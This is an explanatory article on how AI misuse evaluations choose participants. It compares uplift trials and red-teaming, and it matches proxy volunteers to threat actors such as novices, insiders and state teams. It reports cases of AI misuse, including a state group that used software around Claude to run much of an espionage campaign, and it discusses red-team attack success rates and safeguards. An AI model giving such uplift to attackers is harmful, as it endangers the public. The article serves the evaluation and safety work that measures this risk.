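# Who takes part in AI misuse evaluations: experts, students and the threat actors they stand for

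## What do these evaluations measure, and how are participants chosen?

An AI misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system would help someone cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable systems run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups also run them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have tied some of their safety commitments to the results.

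Many evaluations involve no human users. Researchers ask the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers, which does not show what a person could do with the model's help. Two other methods involve people. In an uplift study, researchers run an experiment, usually a randomised one, to measure uplift, which is how much access to AI improves a person's performance compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and search for harmful behaviour or ways to misuse a system.

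Governments and companies worry about threat actors, meaning people or groups that would try to cause the harm in question. Researchers cannot advertise for such people, so students, professionals and paid volunteers take part instead, as proxy participants. A careful researcher can find out what AI did for those participants, but the decision about releasing the model concerns the target population, meaning the people about whom the researchers want to draw a conclusion.

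Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain this step with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. The figures accurately describe those patients. But a doctor who concludes that the treatment is better is making an inference about a wider population of patients, and needs grounds beyond the two percentages.

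### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial is a useful example because the researchers published nearly every step.

The researchers recruited 153 adults by advertising around Boston, at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Participants had to be able to attend for the whole period and have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Before the researchers divided them into arms, everyone took safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs. The course gave all participants basic AI literacy, which is skill in getting useful work from an AI system and spotting its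 errors. Without it, a poor result in the AI arm might only mean that people did not know how to use the tool.

An independent statistician then used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms had internet access. The AI arm could also use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while network filters blocked the control arm from all known LLM tools. The control arm's tools matter a good deal because uplift is the difference between the arms. If the researchers had also blocked search engines, that difference would have combined the help from AI with the help from web search.

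Participants know whether they are using an AI, but the scorers don't have to. In this trial, two couriers collected samples labeled only with code names, and staff assessed them in batches that mixed both arms. The researchers also registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm and compared the success rates.

In a hypothetical study, researchers give 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory-planning exercise, which each person either passes or fails. They randomly assign 100 people to a control arm and 100 to an AI arm. If 25 people pass in the control arm and 50 pass in the AI arm, the uplift is 25 percentage points or, as a ratio, 2 (50 divided by 25).

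Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio has no units, so readers can compare a study that counts passes with one that awards marks. It is undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds, since H is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the AI may have enabled people to do a task they could not do at all without it. In a small study, however, H can be zero by chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control arm of 20 would still contain no successes about 36% of the time.

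They also want researchers to test the AI alone on the same tasks. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether high-scoring participants in the AI arm contributed anything or merely copied the model's answer.

### How red-teaming differs

Red-teamers look for failures. A single conversation in which a model gives dangerous help is a finding, whoever held the conversation, and establishing that it happened requires no control group. But it doesn't show how much the help added to what the person could already do. Red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe, so a web search may have given the same answer.

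The choice of participants depends partly on the purpose of the exercise. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list discovering new risks first among their aims, and they expect the best mix of people to vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience with disinformation and biased images mattered more for DALL-E 3, an image generator.

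A search for failures benefits from a varied team because similar people tend to look in similar places. A tenth virologist will probably try much the same things as the first nine. Someone with no technical training may find a failure that no expert thought to look for, and *Reality Check* (2025) argues for including members of the public on those grounds. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that a team's make-up biases its findings, and they want reports to name the significant risk areas that the team knowingly left untested.

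An uplift study produces an estimate, and variety for its own sake does not improve it. If the target population is people without laboratory training, including ten virologists pulls the sample average away from that population's average. The participants should resemble the people the decision is about, even if that makes the group uniform.

The two methods differ less when red-teamers publish rates. Many now report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew out the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate is also an estimate, and that it needs a threat model stating what counts as success, what distribution of harmful requests the attempts represent, and what resources and information attackers have. A team leader who picks people for variety isn't matching them to any such distribution, so a 30 per cent success rate describes only that team's attempts,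 not a wider population of attacks.

### Random assignment and random sampling

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance only to divide the people who have already joined into groups, a step called random assignment. Each group gets a similar mix of talent, patience, schooling and other traits, including ones nobody measured, apart from differences that arise by chance. If the groups' results differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the AI.

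In random sampling, researchers invite people at random from a list of the target population, so that the sample resembles the population. No such list exists for threat actors, so uplift studies rely on convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to reach. Most of the practitioners' studies that Paskov and colleagues examined used them.

Random assignment protects the comparison within a study, but it does not improve external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and tasks outside the study. Suppose the recruiting posters for the invented trial hung in a science building, so that 160 of the 200 volunteers had taken a laboratory course, and random assignment put 80 trained and 20 untrained people in each arm. The arms would be comparable, but the result might not hold for a population with less training.

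| Volunteers | Passes in control arm | Passes in AI arm | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a laboratory course | 24 of 80 (30%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 30 | 2 |
| Without one | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 | 2 |
| Whole sample | 25 of 100 (25%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 | 2 |

Suppose that only one in ten members of the target population has taken such a course. If the uplift is generally 30 points for trained people and 5 points for untrained people, the average uplift in the target population is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5, or 7.5 points, compared with the 25 points reported in the trial. The randomisation worked, since the two arms matched each other exactly, but neither arm matched the target population. Adding another thousand volunteers from the same building would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

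In this example, prior training is an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of the uplift. A skewed sample distorts the average uplift only if it is skewed on an effect modifier. If AI had added 25 points for both trained and untrained people, the location of the posters would not have affected the average uplift.

Whether a characteristic modifies the effect can also depend on the measure. AI raises the success rate by 5 percentage points among untrained people and by 30 among trained people, but it doubles the rate in both groups. The rate therefore also doubles among both the volunteers and the target population. The ratio alone doesn't show that the target population's rate rises from 7.5% to 15% rather than from 25% to 50%.

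Researchers can test whether a characteristic is an effect modifier by checking whether a statistical model fits the data better when it lets the uplift vary with that characteristic. Hong and colleagues did this for prior biology experience on one of their five tasks and found no sign of a difference. Because they had admitted nobody with more than two weeks of practice, the test compared people with little experience to people with slightly more, and it does not show how experts would have fared.

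OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than the researchers had expected. Although the random assignment was sound, OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

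Some studies compare each participant's work with AI to the same person's work without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten of their participants alternate between the two from task to task. This removes differences in ability between people from the estimate, but it does not show whom those ten people resemble.

### What counts as a novice, a student or an expert

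The labels that researchers give their participants are a poor guide to how closely those participants resemble the threat actors they stand for. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both write about novices in biology, but they use different rules for who counts as one. In cybersecurity, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) applies the word to a single undergraduate who used AI to attempt tasks like those in a national hacking competition.

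| Study | Label | Rule for inclusion | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novice | No more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main laboratory techniques | 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, half from biological fields |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novice | "Little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments", by their own account | 10 people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, three with master's degrees; 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program |
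| Schachner | Novice | No prior hacking experience | One undergraduate |
| OpenAI | Student | At least one university-level biology course | 50 people, median age 25 |
| OpenAI | Expert | A PhD and professional laboratory experience | 50 people |

The rules differ in kind as well as in strictness. OpenAI's rule for students requires at least one biology course but sets no maximum, so a person with five years of courses also qualifies. This helps to explain why the cohort was more experienced than planned. Hong and colleagues set a maximum, but only for hands-on laboratory work. A computational biologist with a doctorate who had never worked in a laboratory would have met their limit on experience. A biology undergraduate who has attended lectures but done little laboratory work could be classed as a novice in one study and a student in another.

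"Novice" also describes a person's skill in only one field. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were beginners in biology but had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them. The researchers describe their pool as ranging from undergraduates to expert red-teamers. A threat actor described as a novice might have the same mix of skills, or might be inexperienced in both biology and AI.

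The meaning of "expert" also varies between studies. OpenAI's experts were participants in the experiment, and half of them had access to AI. Zhang and colleagues used experts only to set a reference score. Those experts worked without AI for 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while the novices in the experiment had up to 90 minutes on several of the same tests. The term is broader still in red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues recruit people for their knowledge of a subject or their skill in adversarial testing, so a red-team expert may know no biology.

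## Which threat actors are participants meant to represent?

Researchers can't judge how well a participant represents a threat actor without a description of that actor. The descriptions with the most practical effect are in AI developers' safety frameworks, which set the capability thresholds at which a company adds stronger protections to a model. Many of these thresholds specify a kind of user as well as a task.

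### The users in the developers' thresholds

OpenAI has two such documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and has two levels, High and Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, applies parts of that policy in three tiers to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

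| Threshold | User named | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High (also Tier 2) | "Novice" actors, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical (also Tier 3) | "An expert", or no user at all | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production process without human intervention |
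| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Tier 1 | "Experts" | At most minor uplift or lower barriers |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | Automating attacks, or the search for useful security flaws, so that operations can grow |
| OpenAI, cyber, Tier 2 | "Small organizations" | The same as High |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (also Tier 3) | None, beyond whoever sets the goal | Attacks on many well-defended systems without human intervention, or new strategies carried out from start to finish |
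| Anthropic, known types of weapon | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | "A well-resourced team" | Work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists |

OpenAI's definition of "novice" is narrower than the everyday meaning because it excludes people with no scientific background. Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics is easier to match with real people, though most participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were still undergraduates. The ten people in Zhang and colleagues' study who came mostly from the humanities and social sciences had less technical training than either company describes.

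Experts appear in both the lowest and the highest of OpenAI's biological tiers because each tier combines a type of user with an outcome. Getting slightly faster at a familiar task makes an expert only a little more dangerous, whereas becoming able to make something new creates a threat that did not exist before. A study that gives experts routine tasks therefore cannot show whether a model has reached Tier 3, however large the uplift.

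Anthropic says in a footnote that its well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team lacks a specialist whom only a few hundred people in the world could replace, and the question is whether the model can fill that gap. Neither Hong and colleagues nor OpenAI, in its 2024 study of experts and students, recruited a team like this.

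The user described in Anthropic's thresholds has changed over time. The revision log in Anthropic (2026) lists a March 2025 threshold for "moderately resourced state programs" and a May 2026 change to the threshold for new weapons. The July 2026 policy has no separate chemical or biological threshold for states. It mentions users backed by leading states under a different threshold, for models that automate research and development.

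The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Control groups in recent studies can usually use today's internet but not AI, which matches neither baseline exactly.

The cyber thresholds give researchers less guidance on whom to recruit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places the company's Astra model at the Critical cyber level, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". The operator's skill matters less for such a model. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the threshold's wording may change.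 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Instead, Anthropic assesses cyber risks in tiers under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. In April, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and protective measures before a model reaches the more serious Critical Capability Level. The same update strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, who might steal a model and may not resemble the people who would ask it for help.

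Where a threshold names no user, researchers have to choose a target population. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to study attackers below the level of expert offensive cyber researchers. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues therefore recruited 157 people in several tiers of skill and treated them as proxies for "lower-skilled threat actors". Their results do not apply to state teams or professional criminals who already have expert offensive cyber skills.

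### What training past attackers had

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran one of the best-documented private programmes to make biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed it in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had left graduate research at Kyoto University to join the sect. Masami Tsuchiya, its leading chemist, had a master's degree. They worked with a physician and other members, using money and laboratories provided by the sect.

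Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. In the early 1990s members tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone, and later genetic tests indicated that the anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. The sect's chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, and its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people.

Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were probably more accessible to such groups than biological ones. They also found that the sect's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund projects but distorted its judgement of how well they were going. Endo's failure may therefore partly reflect the organisation around him, and it does not show that someone with his training must fail. An experiment with individual volunteers would not reproduce that organisation.

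Endo also fits badly into the cohorts researchers use. He had not finished a doctorate, so he would not have counted as an expert in OpenAI's 2024 study, and he had far too much laboratory experience to join Hong and colleagues' trial as a novice.

Members of the Rajneeshee religious community in Oregon had less scientific training than Aum's members and a more modest aim. In 1984 they contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to test a plan for keeping voters away from a county election. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török et al., 1997) reports 751 cases and no deaths. A nurse who ran the community's medical services directed the work, and the community had its own medical laboratory. Ordinary clinical skills were enough to make people ill with a common bacterium. Aum's better-trained members failed at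 the much harder task of killing on a large scale.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made seventeen others ill, probably came from someone with far more expertise. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

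*Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to a flask Ivins was responsible for, but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The Council's committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and it did not rule on Ivins's guilt. The letters are still the usual example of an attack by an expert insider, though the case that Ivins was the insider rests heavily on other evidence.

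### Evidence from larger groups

Three cases are too few to show what is typical. Binder and Ackerman's Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database covers many more attempts to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, from 1990 onward. It includes plots and failed attempts as well as attacks, and chemical incidents outnumber biological ones. The database counts incidents, so a group with several plots appears several times. It is therefore more useful for seeing what people tried than for calculating perpetrators' average level of education.

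For *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog (2016) collected biographies of nearly 500 Islamist extremists, mainly from Muslim-majority countries. Of the university-educated extremists whose subject they could identify, about 45% had studied engineering, well above the share among students in their home countries. So a technical education is not unusual among violent extremists, at least in this movement. Engineers were rare among the left-wing extremists examined for comparison.

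However, a technical degree is weak evidence of relevant practical experience. A civil engineer has the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's threshold but may never have worked in a biology laboratory. Gambetta and Hertog also doubted that groups had mainly sought out engineers for their technical skills, and favoured explanations based on frustrated careers and personality. They could establish the subject of study for fewer than half of the people in their sample, and leaders and people who stood trial probably left fuller biographies than ordinary members.

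### The people caught misusing AI in cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because AI companies can examine the accounts of people who have already tried to use their models for harm. Reports from 2025 describe attackers with a wide range of skill. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) found that state-backed groups used Gemini models mostly to speed up ordinary work such as research and coding. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described someone who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) but seemed unable to build essential parts of it without AI.

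In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat from the user, the model's contribution and the possible damage.

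Skilled and unskilled users differed less than one might expect. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the short version of the study, reports that the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so differences in measured skill accounted for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components.

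That result depends on how Anthropic measured skill. Claude graded each user from their prompts and use of tools. Nobody tested these users without AI or checked their qualifications. Someone who directed an AI agent to produce professional-looking code might have been graded too high, while an experienced attacker who asked short, simple questions might have been graded too low. If the grades are noisy, the true relationship between skill and risk could be stronger than 0.28.

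Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled. But the study has no control arm, so the risk score doesn't measure what an attacker would have managed without AI. A state team could receive a high score for an operation it could have carried out more slowly without AI.

Most of the recorded activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to write malicious software and 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues report more low- and mid-skill users seeking help during live operations, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

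At the other extreme, a state-sponsored group received the maximum score of 100 for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack while people chose the strategy and made a few important decisions. A list of techniques would not have shown that skill, and an evaluation that tested participants on one technique at a time might not have either.

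### Why the record is a poor sample of future attackers

All of this evidence overrepresents people who were noticed. Anthropic studied only accounts it had caught and banned, and of those, only the ones with enough detail to analyse, which probably excluded people who gave up after a few questions. The data also doesn't include people who used other companies' models or ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

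Biological attacks can also go unrecognised. Health officials at first blamed food handlers for the Oregon outbreak, and the deliberate contamination was discovered about a year later, after the community's leader publicly accused former aides. Aum's failed biological attacks became widely known only after the sect had killed people with sarin. If the sarin programme had also failed, Endo might not appear in the historical record.

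Attackers who succeed are also more likely to be remembered. Suppose 100 novices and 10 experts attempt a similar attack, and 2% of the novices and 50% of the experts succeed. That leaves 2 successful novices and 5 successful experts, so experts make up 71% of the successful attackers but only 9% of those who tried. A researcher who relied on the successful cases would wrongly conclude that most attackers are experts.

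Now suppose AI raises the novices' success rate to 10% and leaves the experts' rate unchanged. The successful group becomes 10 novices and 5 experts, although the same people tried. Nearly all the historical attackers worked without AI, so their training partly reflects how difficult the work was at the time. If AI removes some of that difficulty, people with less training could become more common among successful attackers even if nobody's motives change.

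AI could also change who attempts an attack. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of a simulated attack. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which they call "onboarding" uplift. Most of their estimates were not statistically significant. Because their volunteers had already agreed to take part in a cybersecurity study, the experiment also could not directly test whether AI would draw in someone who would otherwise never have started.

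### Several target populations

The frameworks and the record suggest at least five target populations. These differ in both resources and skill, so they would need different help from an AI. Which population matters most is a separate question, since novices are far more numerous but experts need less help.

| Target population | Skills and resources | Closest example | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|---|
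| Lone novice | Basic technical education, little practice, little money | The ransomware seller of 2025, if Anthropic judged their skill correctly | Most of the practical knowledge, and perhaps the confidence to begin |
| Partly trained person | Relevant study or clinical work, with important gaps | Endo and the Rajneeshee nurse, though both had a group behind them | The missing steps and help with mistakes |
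| Expert insider | Advanced training, with access to dangerous materials or systems | Ivins, if the FBI was right | Speed, or knowledge outside their specialism |
| Mixed group | People with different skills who share money and facilities | Aum Shinrikyo | A specialist whom the group could not recruit |
| State team | Salaried specialists, government money and official protection | The espionage group of November 2025 | Labour, so that a few operators can run more attacks |

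OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies set thresholds for people with a basic technical background and for experts or well-resourced teams, but have no separate threshold for partly trained people. Endo and the Rajneeshee nurse, both actual perpetrators, had training between those two levels. A study that recruits only beginners and people with doctorates would leave out people with their level of training.

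## Why do recruited participants differ from threat actors?

Researchers can seldom recruit from the target population they have chosen. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a team led by RAND, interviewed people who run uplift studies and asked them about this and other problems. They began with researchers who had published such studies and asked interviewees to suggest others. They approached 53 people, and 16 agreed to interviews lasting 30 to 70 minutes. Two team members separately marked up every transcript for recurring themes.

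The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six dealt with biology, and in seven the researchers tried to measure how much AI might help a threat actor. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers mostly found participants through partner organisations, through social media or by approaching people directly.

According to the interviewees, researchers in many security studies cannot recruit the people they most want to study. In other fields, the obstacle is cost. One interviewee had tested law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. With a bigger budget, that researcher could repeat the study with lawyers and see whether the result held. A researcher who uses biology undergraduates to stand in for terrorists cannot repeat the study with terrorists.

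Another interviewee suggested that companies release products in stages and let researchers compare customers who had access with those still waiting. That would bring real lawyers into a study of legal work. It would help much less with misuse, because threat actors don't identify themselves among the customers.

These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't show how much a mismatch changes a result. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at US institutions and only one worked for an AI company. Two of the interviewers' co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the two sources are not fully independent.

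### Who took part

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The table compares these recruits with those in four larger studies.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment and rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biology experts and 50 students | A PhD and professional laboratory experience for experts; at least one university biology course for students |
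| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 81% undergraduates; 50% from biological sciences, 32% from other sciences and engineering, 18% from other subjects | Boston area; at most two weeks of relevant practice; compulsory safety training; hourly pay and a completion bonus; no study outside sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues, written tasks | 10 people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds | Mostly in-person staff; $28 an hour; usually 1.5 hours per question, with up to 6 on the longest |
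| Zhang and colleagues, coding tasks | 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds | Ability to program in Python; $50 an hour; usually one task each, lasting up to 13 hours |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees | No practical experience of laboratory biology; compulsory safety training; three days of work, with two attempts |
| Aguirre and colleagues (2026) | 157 people in several tiers of skill | Volunteers for a cybersecurity study, as proxies for attackers below expert level |

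In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 81% of participants described as "undergraduates" matches the share without a bachelor's degree (124 of 153). For 22 of those 124, the highest qualification was a high school diploma, so some may not have started university.

### Location, pay and free time

The participants in that trial were unusually good at abstract reasoning, probably in part because they were recruited around Boston, which has many universities. At the end of the study, 127 of them took a standard non-verbal test and averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. A score of 115 is higher than roughly 84% of the population's scores. People who had dropped out early were less likely to take the test, so the average for everyone recruited may have been different.

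Better reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more uplift. In the control arm, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.95 times the odds of completing a task that involved growing cells. If the same relationship held for a group one standard deviation less able, the control arm's success rate would fall from about 55% to about 39%. By an equivalent calculation, the AI arm's would fall from 69% to about 55%. Both arms would do much worse, but uplift would rise from 14 to 16 percentage points.

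Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning ability changed the effect of AI, but their confidence interval is wide. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with the effect on the odds more than doubling, or falling by more than half, for each additional standard deviation of ability. A sample of able people could therefore raise or lower measured uplift. On an easy task, such a sample would tend to lower uplift, because the control group would already do well and leave little room for improvement.

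The trial's schedule also restricted who could join. It ran 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week, from late June to late August, which a student on summer holiday could manage more easily than someone with a full-time job. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions. If the threat actor of interest is free only on evenings and weekends, the control arm had more time to learn without AI than that actor would have, which would lower the measured uplift.

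Pay affects how hard participants try as well as whether they show up. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks earned the same hourly rate however well they did. A control participant with no stake in the answer might give up after a few unsuccessful searches, while someone in the AI arm could copy a plausible answer with little effort. Uplift would then look larger than it would among determined people. But a bored participant might accept the model's first answer without checking it, which would make uplift look smaller.

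Researchers could instead pay for good results, but Paskov and colleagues note that this gives the control arm a reason to cheat. If control participants secretly use AI, the two arms become more alike and measured uplift falls. In the Boston-area trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that large rewards might attract people who care mainly about the money, and that ethical rules limit how much researchers can offer.

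People also choose whether to volunteer. Those who sign up for a study of AI may like the technology and work harder to get useful answers from it, which would raise uplift. Volunteers who hoped to use AI may be discouraged if they are assigned to the control arm, which would also raise uplift. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this discouragement, since the two arms reported similar effort and frustration. Volunteers may also be more curious about science than the target population, which would help both arms.

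### Vetting, motive and time limits

Safety rules exclude some of the people who might most resemble a threat actor. Hong and colleagues turned away anyone who would not follow laboratory rules, and the Los Alamos volunteers already worked for a national security laboratory. Careful, cooperative people probably do better both with AI and without it, so vetting could raise or lower measured uplift.

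Confidentiality has a more predictable effect. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed not to share the questions they were working on, so they could not ask a knowledgeable friend for help. If the threat actor could ask one, the study would overstate uplift, because the AI would be replacing human advice that the control arm was not allowed to seek.

Participants also have permission to ask about dangerous subjects. A threat actor might avoid commercial AI for fear of arrest, or ask such vague questions that the answers are of little use. Hong and colleagues also removed an obstacle by supplying models without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both differences would make a study overstate the uplift for a threat actor using a commercial service. The effect of the safeguards may be small, however. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where the models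 kept their safeguards, about 90% of participants in the AI arm gave no indication that the safeguards caused them difficulty, although unlike threat actors they did not risk prison by asking.

A determined threat actor may keep trying for much longer than a volunteer would. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it, and that attempts are independent. After one attempt the uplift is 5 points. After 20 attempts, 64% of people without AI and 88% of people with it would have succeeded at least once, an uplift of 24 points. After 100 attempts nearly everyone would have succeeded, and the uplift would be less than 1 point. A study that allows one or two attempts may therefore understate the uplift for a fairly persistent person and overstate it for an extremely persistent one. AI would still save the extremely persistent person a lot of time,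 but a measure of eventual success wouldn't show it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb to account for persistence, in which the number of people in the AI arm is about one divided by the chance that the threat actor gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs at least 100 people. They think this would be enough to notice a kind of success that happens about 1% of the time, but 100 people would produce at least one such success only about 63% of the time. A hundred people who each try once are also a poor substitute for one person who tries a hundred times and learns from the failures.

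Time limits can raise or lower the measured uplift from AI. AI can save a beginner hours of reading, so a short deadline favours the AI arm on a task that the control arm would eventually finish. The same deadline hides any uplift in completion if the task is too long for either arm. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, though few people in either arm finished the main sequence of tasks.

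### Working alone

Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. A control participant who got stuck could look up other people's old problems, but only participants in the AI arm could describe their own experiment and get a reply. This arrangement overstates uplift for a threat actor who is willing to ask strangers for advice, but the isolation is realistic for one who tells nobody what he is doing.

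The Los Alamos pilot also kept participants apart, partly to stop them copying one another. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a lone or mostly isolated person in mind, and they say groups need to be studied too.

A group that already includes a biologist may get less from AI than a lone beginner would. But a group could also use AI better than one person would. If one person in five can get good help from a model, a randomly chosen group of five has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them, who can then help the others. The average result for people working alone could therefore understate how much AI would help the group.

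### Prior training and AI literacy

Participants described as "novices" or "non-STEM" sometimes have relevant training. Those in the Boston-area trial averaged between 4 and 5 points on a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, and about half of those points came from pipetting, a basic technique for measuring liquids. Zhang and colleagues call their smaller cohort "non-STEM", but one member had an associate's degree in computer science and another had studied computer networking.

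Relevant training improves the control arm's results, which leaves less room for uplift. It can also help people in the AI arm ask better questions and notice when the model is wrong. If participants have more training than the target population, the study could therefore underestimate or overestimate that population's uplift.

The effect of AI literacy is easier to predict. Knowing how to question a chatbot doesn't help control participants, so this skill should mainly help the AI arm. Measured uplift will probably be too high if participants use AI better than threat actors do, and too low if they use it worse.

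An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well users can exploit AI now with how well they will do a few years after a model's release. Even a sample that perfectly matched today's threat actors would measure only how well they can exploit AI now. If they improve with practice, the result will become an underestimate even though the model hasn't changed.

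How much someone uses a model is a poor measure of their skill with it. After the same four-hour course, people in Hong and colleagues' AI arm generated anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although images can show problems that a beginner may struggle to describe. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Better questioning might not have helped much with manual work, but people who were stuck may also have sent more messages.

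Zhang and colleagues' study gives clearer evidence that participants didn't use everything the models could do, because models working alone often outscored people using models. A more skilled user, or one more willing to accept the model's answer, might have shown greater uplift on those written and computer-based tasks.

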